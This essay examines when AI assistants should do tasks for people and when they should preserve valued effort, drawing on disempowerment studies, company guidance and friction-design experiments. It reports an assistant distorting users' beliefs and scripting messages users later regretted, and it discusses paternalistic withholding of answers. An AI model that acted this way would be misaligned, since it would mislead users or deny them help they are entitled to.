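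People's wishes about themselves can be poor guides, too. If a man wishes he enjoyed baking bread only because his friends bake, buying a loaf does him no harm. The philosopher Suzy Killmister considers people who deliberately eat a Twinkie, a packaged cake, knowing that it fails their own standards of taste. She argues that philosophers have treated two kinds of endorsement as one, and that both contribute to autonomy. Someone might similarly think an AI-written birthday poem is bad poetry and still be happy to have asked for it. Using an assistant against one's own standards does not always mean that something has gone wrong.

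Frankfurt's distinction matters most when people say they have this kind of conflict. If a user says she wishes she wrote more of her own letters, a developer who counts only her requests ignores something she has said.

### When other people choose convenience

Even if assistants benefit everyone who uses them, they may leave other people worse off. In October 2026, decomp.dev, a website for people who decompile video games as a hobby, announced that it was closing. Decompiling a game means working backwards from the finished game to readable source code. According to *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), people do this to run games on new machines, modify them, find glitches, recover lost code or just enjoy the challenge. A moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years.

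The site had existed only since 2024. According to Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index*, its creator wanted to track these projects in one place and help the community grow. Each project had a progress bar, and watching it rise kept the volunteers motivated. Then AI models such as GPT-6 Astra became good enough to do much of the work. Some people copied unfinished projects, had AI complete them and gave little or nothing back to the volunteers who had started them. The site's creator, known as Encounter, called these copies "hostile forks" and said the progress bars had turned decompilation into "a hollow numbers game".

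In a statement quoted in VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Encounter accepted that AI can greatly speed up decompilation when people use it properly, but complained that it had broken the community. Many hobbyists wanted to understand how the games they loved worked, while some of the people releasing quick versions for PC had no idea how the code worked. McClure (2026) reports in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that some decompilation communities have given up altogether.

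The people who wanted to play an old game on a PC presumably got what they chose, at least when the new version worked. The volunteers can still decompile games by hand, but no longer as members of a community in which a rising progress bar meant that people had worked hard together. A volunteer who chooses to keep working by hand cannot restore that alone.

One reply is that hobbyists have no right to other people's participation. If a tennis club closes because its members take up golf, the golfers have not wronged anyone. Modders and archivists also gain from faster decompilation, and their gains may well outweigh the volunteers' loss. Part of the harm came from bad manners, since people could have used AI and still worked with the original teams. These points are fair, but they involve weighing one group's gains against another's losses, and the argument from free choice leaves out the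 group that loses.

Huge numbers of people still play chess and run, many of them in clubs, even though machines outperform them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a cheap phone can now beat any human player. Cars have been faster than runners for more than a century.

Decompilation was more vulnerable than chess or running. People can still play chess after a computer wins a game, and they can still go for a run when cars are faster. But once somebody has published working code for a video game, much of the puzzle is gone for everyone else. Competitive chess and running also have rules against using machines, and although players sometimes cheat, everybody agrees on what cheating is. The decompilers disagreed about whether to use AI at all, and Koebler reports that Encounter could no longer keep track of which projects were mainly human work.

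People also do these activities for different reasons. As Verbeek pointed out, people don't run to get somewhere. But decompilation brought together people who enjoyed the puzzle and people who wanted the code, and AI gave the second group a reason to leave. Even if an activity survives, some people who did it to be the best may leave, as Lee Sedol left Go.

By these standards, other people's use of AI assistants poses little threat to someone programming their own small game at weekends, because nobody else is competing to finish it. Personal letters are more at risk because no rules forbid using AI to write them, and readers often can't tell who did the work.

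Other people's choices can also put pressure on someone who would rather do things herself. Ghosh and colleagues argue that companies and markets are making chatbots a normal part of work, even though adoption often looks like a personal choice. An employee who likes writing her own reports may find that her manager now expects three a day. If she starts using an assistant to keep her job, it will look as if she prefers convenience.

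### What users approve of and what they regret

The study by Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, offers some evidence of how often people get help that goes against their own values. They used AI models to analyse 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. By their definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

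- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- their value judgements are not authentically their own;
- their actions do not fit their values.

The researchers use "values" to mean deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, rather than passing preferences. A chat rarely reveals these principles, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower someone. Asking an assistant to make an important personal decision creates that potential, even if the decision turns out to suit the user.

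Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe risks to people's value judgements and actions were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. When moderate risks are included, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had some disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

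The risk to people's actions is the most relevant to valued effort. It often arose when Claude wrote complete scripts for users, most commonly for their personal relationships. Some people asked for one romantic message after another, and received exact wording, emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before replying. A few later told Claude they regretted sending what it had written, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Signs that someone had acted against their values appeared in only 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million. Sharma and colleagues think this is an underestimate, because people who regret a message may never tell Claude.

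The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Risky conversations received above-average approval for all three kinds of risk. Approval was far below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, which is unsurprising because regret was one of those signs. But approval was still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. People apparently mark an assistant down only for harm they notice, and the gradual loss of a skill is easy to miss.

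These ratings are limited evidence against the defence of convenience. Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. Conversations with the potential for harm may also not have caused any. In a separate test with 360 invented conversations, Sharma and colleagues had a standard preference model choose among up to 32 possible replies. Its choices were disempowering about as often as replies picked without it. Training on approval may therefore neither discourage disempowering replies nor strongly encourage them.

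For Sharma and colleagues, losing a skill such as navigating by the stars is disempowering only if a person needs it to perceive the world accurately, make her own value judgements or act on her values. Writing can be such a skill. If a woman can no longer find words for what she thinks of her sister, she may approve a toast written for her without realising that it isn't quite true. A sailor who loves navigating by the stars would be acting against her values if she let a machine do it every night because that was easier, though losing the skill would not disempower her if she stopped caring about it.

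The researchers also concede that the high approval might reflect a robust human desire to defer. They note that children properly defer to their parents, and that adults sometimes choose relationships in which someone else has authority. People are often right to leave decisions to doctors, accountants and spouses, so wanting to defer to an assistant is not in itself a sign of confusion.

Suppose a retired teacher who has written her own Christmas letters for forty years decides in October to let an assistant write this year's from her notes. She can still write well, and she does not wish she felt differently about it. Some of her friends may be disappointed, which is a reason to consider them but hardly a reason to think she is mistaken about what she wants. The defence of convenience seems right in a case like hers. An assistant that received the same request from someone else would not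 know whether these things were true of them.

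## What should an assistant aim at, so that it can tell valued effort from unwanted effort?

If a retired teacher has happily given up writing her Christmas letters, an assistant should write them for her. Another woman might make the same request after meaning for years to write to her friends herself, and she may need different help. An assistant can treat the two women differently only if its developers train it to aim at something more than carrying out requests. Developers can choose from at least five alignment targets. The table shows what each would probably lead an assistant to do in the four test cases.

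| Target | Insurance claim | Wedding speech | Algebra homework | Computer game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate preferences | Fill in the form | Write the whole speech | Solve all twenty exercises | Do whatever the hobbyist asks |
| Reflective preferences | Fill in the form | Write it only if she would be glad of that later | Give hints to a student who would want to have learned algebra | Fix the bug for someone who loves designing levels, but not for someone who loves the puzzle |
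| Long-term wellbeing | Fill in the form | Encourage her to write it if that would bring her closer to her sister | Give hints if algebra will matter in the student's life | Keep the hobby rewarding |
| The user's capabilities | Fill in the form and explain the policy | Teach her to write and give speeches | Give hints | Teach debugging, even to someone who only likes designing levels |
| Norms for a good assistant | Fill in the form and let the householder check it | Ask which parts she wants help with | Act as a good tutor would | Ask which parts the hobbyist wants to do |

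All five aims lead to roughly the right answer for the insurance claim, so the choice between them matters mainly when a person may value the effort.

### What people want now, and what they would want on reflection

A developer who aims at immediate preferences measures what users ask for, which replies they choose and how they rate them. These data are plentiful and easy to collect, and they lead to good help with most chores. They lead to poor help for the student who planned on Saturday to practise, because present bias can make a person's choice a poor guide to what benefits them. The data also go out of date because, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out, training data stay fixed after collection while users keep changing. A hobbyist who only wanted a working game in March may have come to enjoy debugging by October.

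Many of the ratings used in training don't record users' preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that annotators usually judge how well a reply meets a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness, rather than what they would want for themselves. For example, an annotator who marks a full algebra solution as more helpful isn't preparing for an exam, as the student asking for help might be.

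Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think training on such judgements can work well in narrow situations where people know how to weigh the things they care about. Their examples are buying groceries, planning travel and solving maths homework. The homework example fits only once the student has decided to have it solved. She can easily weigh a solution's correctness against its length, but she may be torn about whether to get the answers at all.

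A developer who aimed at reflective preferences would have to estimate what each user would want after informed thought. The developer could collect some evidence by asking people a month later whether they were glad of the help. This target suits valued effort well because it differs for the three hobbyists who want the same bug fixed. But nobody can observe what a person would have wanted if she had thought it through. The assistant has to predict it, and its predictions may reflect what its developers admire more than anything about her.

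Even a perfect prediction would not settle every case. If someone changes her mind because she has learned new facts, an assistant can reasonably aim at her later, better-informed preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish this from a change in values, as when someone practises an art form to appreciate it better. Her new preferences are not simply a corrected version of the old ones. The woman with a wedding speech to write might discover a love of writing if she struggled through it, or she might stay indifferent and be content. In either case, she could endorse her preference on reflection.

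### Wellbeing over the long term

A developer aiming at long-term wellbeing would track how users' lives go over months or years, perhaps by surveying their health, friendships and satisfaction. The developer would then count a hobbyist's empty weekends as a loss even if he never connected them with the assistant that finished his game. But the evidence would arrive late, and empty weekends have many possible causes.

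The developer would also need a theory of what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree about that. If only experiences matter, for example, Borgmann's jogger loses nothing by accepting the simulator. A company that trained a popular assistant on one theory would be choosing that theory for all the assistant's users, most of whom would never know.

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from Claude and which it uses in training. *Claude's Constitution* lists a user's wellbeing as something Claude should consider alongside their immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards and autonomy. To avoid imposing one idea of a good life, it draws on common wisdom about how to be a good presence in someone's life. For instance, people generally regard flattery as corrosive and moralising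 as disrespectful, and they recognise support for a person's growth as real care.

This rules out some bad behaviour but doesn't settle the harder cases. If someone who has never given a speech asks an assistant to write one for her, supporting her growth might mean coaching her, while avoiding paternalism would mean writing the speech.

### What the user is able to do

A developer could instead aim to increase what users are able to do. Researchers have a mathematical version of this target, called empowerment, which measures how much influence a person's actions have over what happens next:

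*empowerment = the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the state that follows*

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Suppose someone can press any of eight buttons, and each opens a different door. Knowing which button they pressed tells you which of the eight doors is open, so their empowerment is 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If every button opened the same door, their empowerment would be zero. An assistant that repaired the buttons would increase the person's empowerment without knowing which room they wanted to enter, which is the main attraction of the idea.

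Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied it to coding assistants. They wanted to fix a common annoyance, in which an assistant writes a large block of code and the programmer accepts it, then has to repair the part that rests on a wrong assumption. Empowerment is hard to calculate for text, so they used predictability as a stand-in. When the next few lines are obvious, the programmer's choices have little influence on the result, and the assistant may as well write those lines. The training works as follows:

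1. The researchers take a program that a person has written and cut it at a random point.
2. A language model estimates how likely each following piece of text is.
3. The researchers multiply these probabilities together until the product falls below a chosen threshold.
4. They train the assistant to write up to that point and then stop.

If the threshold is 0.5 and the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the running product is 0.9, 0.81, 0.65 and 0.19. The assistant learns to supply the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer, because the fourth is probably a real decision. The method doesn't need user ratings.

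In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but participants accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In tests with a simulated programmer, it nearly tripled the success rate on difficult problems compared with an assistant trained in a more standard way.

These results are encouraging for a hobbyist who wants to design a game without typing the routine parts. They also show that an assistant can do less and please people more. But Ellis and colleagues measured what people preferred and produced, not what they learned or enjoyed, and predictable work is not always unwanted. Software could predict the words "proud of you" in John Seabrook's email to his son, yet those words mattered most. A language model can also predict the steps in a school algebra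 exercise, but the student needs to practise them.

Capabilities are also an ambiguous target, because they could mean what people can do with the assistant or without it. By the first measure, someone with a reliable assistant gains capabilities even while her own skills fade. To count that as a loss, a developer would have to test her without the assistant, as the researchers did in the fractions experiments. An assistant trained to improve those scores might teach debugging to someone who only wanted to design game levels. It would also have no reason to leave a puzzle for a retired engineer who enjoys programming but has nothing more to learn from it. Capabilities are therefore a poor guide to constitutive and expressive effort, and a fair guide to formative effort only when the person wants the skill.

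*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises earlier measures of empowerment for ignoring people's limited rationality, whether they reach their goals, and how to combine the power of several people. It proposes measuring a person's ability to bring about any condition they might desire, even if they do not desire it yet. This would protect MacIntyre's young chess player, who does not yet care about chess.

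Increasing one person's power can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes 106 simulated layouts in which an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. When the researchers added the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's goal, the bystander gained in 52% of the layouts and saw no significant change in the rest, but the user achieved significantly less across all 106. Something similar happened among the hobbyists of decomp.dev, where AI gave more power to people who wanted the code and left fewer unsolved puzzles for everyone else.

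### The norms of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers stop treating preferences as the target. When a system performs a particular role, they argue, it should meet the standards appropriate to that role, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. They suggest that a good assistant:

- does not assume that it knows a person's preferences, or that preferences from one situation apply in another;
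- helps people make hard choices for themselves, without claiming to know which option is best;
- respects people's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and leaves those values room to change;
- respects the preferences and values of other people.

A developer would measure this by asking people to judge replies against such standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that much existing training already works this way, though researchers describe it as learning preferences.

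These norms are hard to apply to assistants because assistants have many roles. A good secretary files the insurance claim, but a good tutor does not do the student's algebra. A student who pastes in twenty exercises has not said whether she wants a tutor or a secretary, so an assistant would have to work out its role before it could apply the right norms. Borgmann's theory has much the same problem, since it is hard to say what a general-purpose machine is for. People also disagree about the norms. David Murray thinks a speaker should agonise over a wedding toast, but Sarah Roth was happy to let ChatGPT write hers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave such disputes open and say that society will have to decide collectively what a good assistant is.

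Norms are still the most promising guide to what an assistant should do, because they can include actions for when it is uncertain, such as asking, offering a choice, or doing what the user requested and mentioning an alternative. The other targets define a good outcome but leave the assistant to guess how to reach it with a user it hardly knows. However, norms can't be used to determine whether a particular person values an effort, and reflective preferences seem the best standard for that. A developer could use both, judging outcomes by whether users would endorse them on reflection and training the assistant to follow norms that usually lead to such outcomes.

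### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Both companies' published guidance combines several of these targets. Askell and colleagues use reflective preferences to judge reliance, accepting the forms that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want a lesson in how to write it. They treat the situation differently if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude isn't in the person's interest.

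By default, then, Claude should deliver the code. A student who mentions an exam in June has given Claude a reason to teach, but a hobbyist who enjoys searching for bugs and doesn't say so will probably get a fix. The general test of reflection would protect him if Claude could apply it, but the exceptions mention only a wish to improve and harmful dependence, not someone who already has the skill and likes using it. Elsewhere Askell and colleagues tell Claude to point out other bugs it notices while fixing one, though not necessarily to fix them. Most programmers would be grateful, but one who likes puzzles might have preferred to find those bugs himself.

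The constitution also limits how Claude can encourage effort. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to water down a task without telling the user, so it should not quietly leave exercises unfinished for a student's own good. It can offer a hint, but it has to be open about holding back the answer. They want it to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they also fault asking too many questions during simple tasks.

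OpenAI rewrote its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. OpenAI organised the new version around five values: faithfulness to human intent (which it calls the foundation), harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The last two bear most directly on effort, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains them. To support human agency, a model should leave people better able to understand their situation, make their own choices and act on them. Care means paying attention to the circumstances of everyone affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

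Strengthening people's ability to act for themselves sounds like a reason to coach, while respecting their choices and doing reliable work sound more like reasons to deliver. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage on how OpenAI wants its models to handle this tension. It says a model that optimises for immediate approval will fail people in situations they didn't foresee. But it also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the person's judgement with its own.

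OpenAI therefore tells the model to consider how users might respond to new information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. Its example is a person who might regret sending an angry email, and it adds that a choice that seems harder at the time may better serve someone's deeper commitments. The model can raise these points when appropriate, but it must not treat its prediction of what a user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision.

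On this guidance, an assistant could ask the algebra student whether she would like to try the first exercise. If she said no, the assistant should normally solve it. The constitution gives Claude slightly more room to act on what it infers about her interests, but little guidance on how to do so. In its one example, a person relies on Claude for emotional support, and Claude provides it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support too. The two approaches may differ very little in practice.

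Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to make difficult decisions. The angry email arguably has this problem, since most people can see why someone might want to wait until morning. It is much harder to tell whether someone working on a bug over the weekend would rather fix it themselves.

### Aims and behaviour

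Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, not how the models actually behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, explains that the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. Training may lag behind the Spec or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI acknowledged in October that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version. Askell and colleagues likewise warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

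In March, OpenAI also released test scenarios and reported that its newer models followed the Spec better than older ones. Those results are some evidence that written guidance can change behaviour, but they came seven months before the new guidance on agency. The scenarios also cover the whole Spec with few examples, so a model could do well on them and still misjudge which hobbyist wants the bug fixed.

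Sharma and colleagues found Claude writing romantic messages for users, but those messages date from the month before Anthropic published the constitution, so we can't tell from them whether the constitution made a difference.

A company's products can also conflict with its written aims. OpenAI promotes its dots as agents that finish work before anyone asks. This is convenient for an invoice, but if an agent wrote a birthday message this way, the user would have no chance to decide to write it herself.

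### When is a question worth the interruption?

Both companies want their models to check with users sometimes, but an assistant that asked about every task would be exhausting. A simple decision model with invented payoffs shows how the choice to ask depends on the chance that the user values the effort, *p*, and the burden of asking, *c*.

| Action | Payoff if the user does not value the effort | Payoff if the user values it |
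|---|---|---|
| Deliver the result | 10 | −6 |
| Coach the user | 2 | 8 |
| Ask, then take the better action | 10 − *c* | 8 − *c* |

The average payoffs are:

*deliver: 10(1 − p) − 6p = 10 − 16p*

*coach: 2(1 − p) + 8p = 2 + 6p*

*ask: 10(1 − p) + 8p − c = 10 − 2p − c*

Delivering beats asking when *p* is below *c*/14, and coaching beats asking when *p* is above 1 − *c*/8. If *c* is 1, the assistant should deliver when *p* is below 0.07, coach when it is above 0.875, and ask in between. If *c* is 4, the limits are 0.29 and 0.5. Once *c* exceeds about 5.1, asking is never the best choice, and the assistant should deliver when *p* is below 0.36 and coach when it is above.

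With some equally invented guesses for *p*, the test cases come out like this:

| Request | *p* | Best action if asking costs 1 | Best action if asking costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claim | 0.02 | Deliver | Deliver |
| Bug in a hobbyist's game | 0.3 | Ask | Ask |
| Wedding speech | 0.6 | Ask | Coach |
| Algebra homework | 0.9 | Coach | Coach |

Under this model, when a question would be little trouble for the user, the assistant should ask it even if there is a 90% chance that the user only wants the result. This seems excessive for most everyday requests. It results from the payoff of −6, which assumes that taking over valued effort does serious harm. If someone slightly enjoys sorting her receipts, the payoff for doing it for her might be 6 rather than −6, and the assistant should then deliver the result whenever *p* is below 0.5. The assistant therefore needs some idea of how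 much the effort matters to the user, as well as how likely it is to matter.

The burden of a question also varies. A person who is already typing can answer "Do you want a hint or the fix?" in a second. An agent that stops at midnight to ask the same thing may do nothing until morning. Someone who has just lost a friend may find it painful to explain why she wants help with a letter. But one answer can cover many requests. If a question has a burden of 4 but settles how the student wants to work for ten weekends, the burden is only 0.4 per weekend.

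The model also assumes that people give the right answer when asked. Suppose a quarter of those who value the effort say "just do it" because they are tired. If asking carries a penalty of 1, it is then the best choice only when *p* is between about 0.10 and 0.61, and above that the assistant should start by coaching. That result is uncomfortable because the assistant would avoid asking people precisely when they might give an answer the developer thinks is wrong. Asking the student on Saturday how she wants to work on Sunday would deal with the problem better.

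Few tasks are wholly valued or unwanted, so an assistant would often do better to apply the model to each part. A hobbyist might have a *p* of 0.9 for finding bugs and 0.05 for resizing artwork. The assistant could resize the artwork and offer a hint about the bug without asking first.

### Which cues could an assistant use?

An assistant has to estimate *p* from whatever it can see. Suppose that 20% of people who ask for a bug fix value the search for the bug. Suppose also that 45% of those people mention that the program is a weekend project, compared with 15% of everyone else. Among people who mention it, the share who value the search is:

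*(0.20 × 0.45) ÷ (0.20 × 0.45 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.43*

If asking costs 4, this remark changes the best action from delivering to asking.

A stated goal is usually the best cue. A learner who writes "I'm trying to get better at Italian" has chosen to tell the assistant what it needs to know. But goals can go out of date, and people have many they never mention.

Past requests give more evidence of what a person usually does, but they can mislead. If the student has asked for full solutions every Sunday, her history shows what she chose on Sundays but not what she planned on Saturdays. The record also depends on what the assistant has offered. If it has always supplied complete answers, the student has had no chance to show that she would have liked a hint. Using past requests also requires storing them, and someone who is happy to get help with a letter to her sister might not want an assistant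 to remember it for years.

The recipient is an important cue for expressive effort. A message to an insurer is probably a chore, and a message to a sister may not be. The request often makes clear who the recipient is. But if it only mentions "Anna", an assistant might have to search the user's email to learn that she is an old friend whose husband has just died. That search would also expose Anna's private affairs to the assistant without her agreement.

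The setting reveals less about any one person, including their private life. An assistant inside a school's homework system can reasonably assume that the exercises are for practice, and one inside accounting software that the user wants the accounts finished. A general chatbot has no such context, and guesses based on age or the time of day will often be wrong. For example, a freelancer may do paid work on Sunday.

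The new Model Spec includes guidance on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. According to Mowshowitz, under this guidance the model should not generalise too far from that context, override the details of a request or reveal private information. These limits are sensible, and the second is especially relevant here because someone who usually writes her own letters may have a good reason to want one written today, and her request should count for more than her habits.

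OpenAI acknowledged in March that a model rarely knows a user's full situation. Agents that read people's email and files can know much more of it, but an assistant does not need to know everything about a person to respect her effort. A question reveals one fact, and she can decline to answer. Asking may interrupt her, but it will often be less intrusive than searching through a year of her private messages.

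### When a skill may not come back

The payoffs so far leave out any effect of one request on the next. If repeated help weakens a skill, each algebra sheet the assistant finishes makes the next one harder to do alone. The loss from one sheet may be tiny, but an assistant that follows the same policy every week contributes to the entire accumulated loss.

Suppose that this lasting loss lowers the payoff from delivering when the student values the effort by another 14 points, from −6 to −20. The assistant should then deliver only when *p* is below *c*/28. This halves the limit, from 0.07 to 0.04 if asking loses 1 point and from 0.29 to 0.14 if it loses 4. The value of *p* at which coaching becomes better than asking does not change, because neither action takes the practice away from a student who wants it.

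People who don't value the effort could lose the skill too. If the developer subtracts 4 points from the payoff for delivering to any user, and asking subtracts 1, the assistant should deliver when the probability that the user values the effort is below 0.06 and coach when it is above 0.75. If the developer subtracts more than 8 points, coaching has the higher payoff even when the assistant is certain that the user wants only the result, so it would coach people who don't want to learn.

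Whether to subtract points when a user loses a skill depends on the alignment target. A developer who aims at capabilities would subtract points for any lost skill, including a sailor's ability to navigate by the stars. One who aims at reflective preferences would subtract nothing if the sailor had thought about it and was happy with satellite navigation. She would subtract a great deal if the assistant kept a student from learning the algebra he needs to become an engineer, even if it bores him now. The experiments do little to narrow down the size of the penalty, because most tested people within minutes of taking the assistant away. Until researchers know how much skill people lose over years and how easily they regain it, a developer could justify coaching almost everybody or almost nobody by changing the penalty.

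## Which designs keep people involved, and when do they become paternalistic?

Deliberate friction is a step that designers add to make the user think or do some of the work before accepting an answer. An AI assistant might offer a hint, ask the user to try first or make the user plan the task. In tests, most of these designs increased people's involvement, but they usually took extra time and annoyed some users. Requiring such a step may be paternalistic, but very few people may use it if it's optional.

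### Hints and attempts before answers

A tutor can give help a little at a time. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a programming tutor with eight levels of help:

1. Encourage the student without adding anything new.
2. Restate or clarify the problem.
3. Point to the relevant concept or definition.
4. Ask a leading question about the next step.
5. Describe the approach in words.
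6. Work through an example on a different problem.
7. Give an outline of the code with the key lines left blank.
8. Give the full working solution.

The system sets the highest level of help a student can get at that point and checks replies against it. For a student stuck on 3x + 7 = 19, help at the fourth level might be the question "What could you do to both sides to get rid of the 7?"

Other tutors limit help or require students to try first. The one in *Plan More, Debug Less* (2025) allows five hints per question and encourages students to describe their progress when they ask for one. In *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), users can unlock a hint or the solution only after attempting the current step. The school-age programmers in *Towards SocratiCode* (2026), a small four-week design study, preferred hints to immediate solutions and wanted several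 tries before they saw the answer. But hints may only prevent harm, as they did for the Turkish maths students, who did about as well with a guided tutor as their classmates did with textbooks.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, compared six chatbot designs that add friction. They asked each of 24 people to write eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words: one with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI, and one with each of the six designs.

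| Design | What the user had to do | Average sense of ownership (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Make a request | 2.0 |
| Four keys | Hold down four keys to see the reply | 3.0 |
| Own attempt first | Draft a response before the chatbot replied | 3.0 |
| Timer | Unlock the reply again every 15 seconds | 3.2 |
| One sentence | Work with one sentence per reply | 3.4 |
| Long request | Write at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long | 3.9 |
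| Questions only | Develop an answer from the chatbot's questions | 4.3 |
| No AI | Write alone | 4.7 |

People took an average of 3.2 minutes with the ordinary chatbot. The questions-only design added 3.0 minutes, and the long request added 3.4. All six designs took longer, on average, than writing without AI, so someone who only wants a paragraph to feel like her own would do better to write it herself.

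Friction makes more sense for someone who also wants help from the assistant. One participant liked the assistant's questions because they gave her directions to think in, while another already knew what to argue and wanted supporting information. The questions also helped people remember what they had written. People scored 0.78 out of 1 on a recall test after writing with the questions, compared with 0.38 after using the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 after writing alone. Asking users for their own attempt first did not clearly improve recall, but it added the least frustration.

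Some people got around the friction by using filler to reach 20 words. One added strings of repeated letters and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies, so their extra work didn't go into the paragraph.

### Feedback on offloading

An assistant can also leave every kind of help available and tell people how they are using it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 704 adults in the UK. People practised ten fraction exercises, most of them with an assistant that explained the method by default and gave the full answer only if they explicitly asked. They then answered six questions without AI.

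Two groups saw a message after each exercise that described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. The message did not tell them to ask for less help. Two groups, one of which also saw the messages, earned points for effort. A correct answer was worth 10 points if they had used no AI or only general guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

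| Group | Exercises where people asked for the full answer | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points for effort | 15% | 58% |
| AI and both | 10% | 64% |

The researchers compared the two groups that got feedback with the two AI groups that did not. Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for the full answer and raised the odds of getting a test question right by 51%. The evidence for better scores is rather weak, since the data are just compatible with no improvement. One of the groups without feedback earned only points, and its low score makes feedback look better. The points made people use the assistant less but did not improve their scores.

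Feedback seems to have made people less likely to keep asking for full answers. About 38% of people in the feedback group asked for at least one, much the same as with AI alone. But after asking for one, people without feedback asked for another on the next exercise 70% of the time, compared with 56% for those with it. Feedback did not seem to make practice more tiring. People who got only feedback rated their mental effort at 7.2 out of 9, compared with 7.6 for those with AI alone.

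However, people who got feedback did only about as well as those who had practised without AI. Maier and colleagues suggest that designers could help people learn how much guidance to ask for, but did not test this. Assistants can sometimes improve on unaided study, since the undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's experiment learned more when they could use ordinary AI. Those students were reading about an unfamiliar topic, where a good explanation can teach a lot. An assistant may add less to fraction practice, because people mostly need to do the fractions themselves.

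Not giving answers by default may have mattered as much as the feedback. In the second of the earlier fractions experiments, most people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. In this study, fewer than 40% of the group with AI alone ever asked for an answer, and the group's test scores were not significantly lower than those of people without AI. Maier and colleagues think that having to ask explicitly may have been enough friction to limit the harm, though they had no group that got answers by default.

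They also propose a version for everyday assistants. The assistant would still give a student the answer to her fifth calculus problem of the week, but it could then point out that it keeps choosing the crucial step for her and offer practice on that step before the exam. This suits formative effort. A retired engineer who programs for fun doesn't need to hear that he is missing practice, but he might like to know that the assistant has found his last five bugs.

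### Making the user plan the task

Designers can add friction before the assistant writes anything. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research experiment that asked 297 US workers to write two professional briefs with an assistant. For the first brief, about half had a scaffold, which consisted of two panels shown after they made a request and before the assistant wrote a draft. The first panel had questions about what message they wanted to convey, who would read it and what the reader should do. The second had choices about the analysis and structure. Nobody had the scaffold for the second brief.

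The scaffold improved the first brief, but by how much is unclear. Human raters scored 117 of the 594 briefs, and the researchers used ten of those to calibrate an AI judge. On the other 107, the human ratings showed a gain of 0.44 points on a four-point scale. The AI judge scored all 594 without their formatting, and its scores showed a gain of only 0.09. Both sets of scores showed a similar advantage in the second brief, so people had probably learned something about planning. Only about half of all participants answered a follow-up survey three days later. Among them, 65% of those who had used the scaffold could name the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others.

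People took 27.8 minutes with the scaffold and 16.4 without it. With the scaffold, they also reported a higher workload, felt less in control and rated the assistant less helpful. The design that produced better work got worse ratings, which is awkward for a developer who trains on them.

In the second task, 119 of the 297 participants copied at least half of the wording of the task description or reminder into the assistant, even though the five best briefs would each earn a £20 bonus. Kewenig and colleagues call this overreliance "in its most complete form". That seems too harsh, because pasting in an assignment is a sensible way to explain it, and people could still edit the result. The copying does suggest that many people won't plan a task for an assistant unless something makes them. Of those who had used the scaffold earlier, 37% copied this much, compared with 44% of the others, a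 difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers expect people who have the choice to turn down a tool that feels less helpful.

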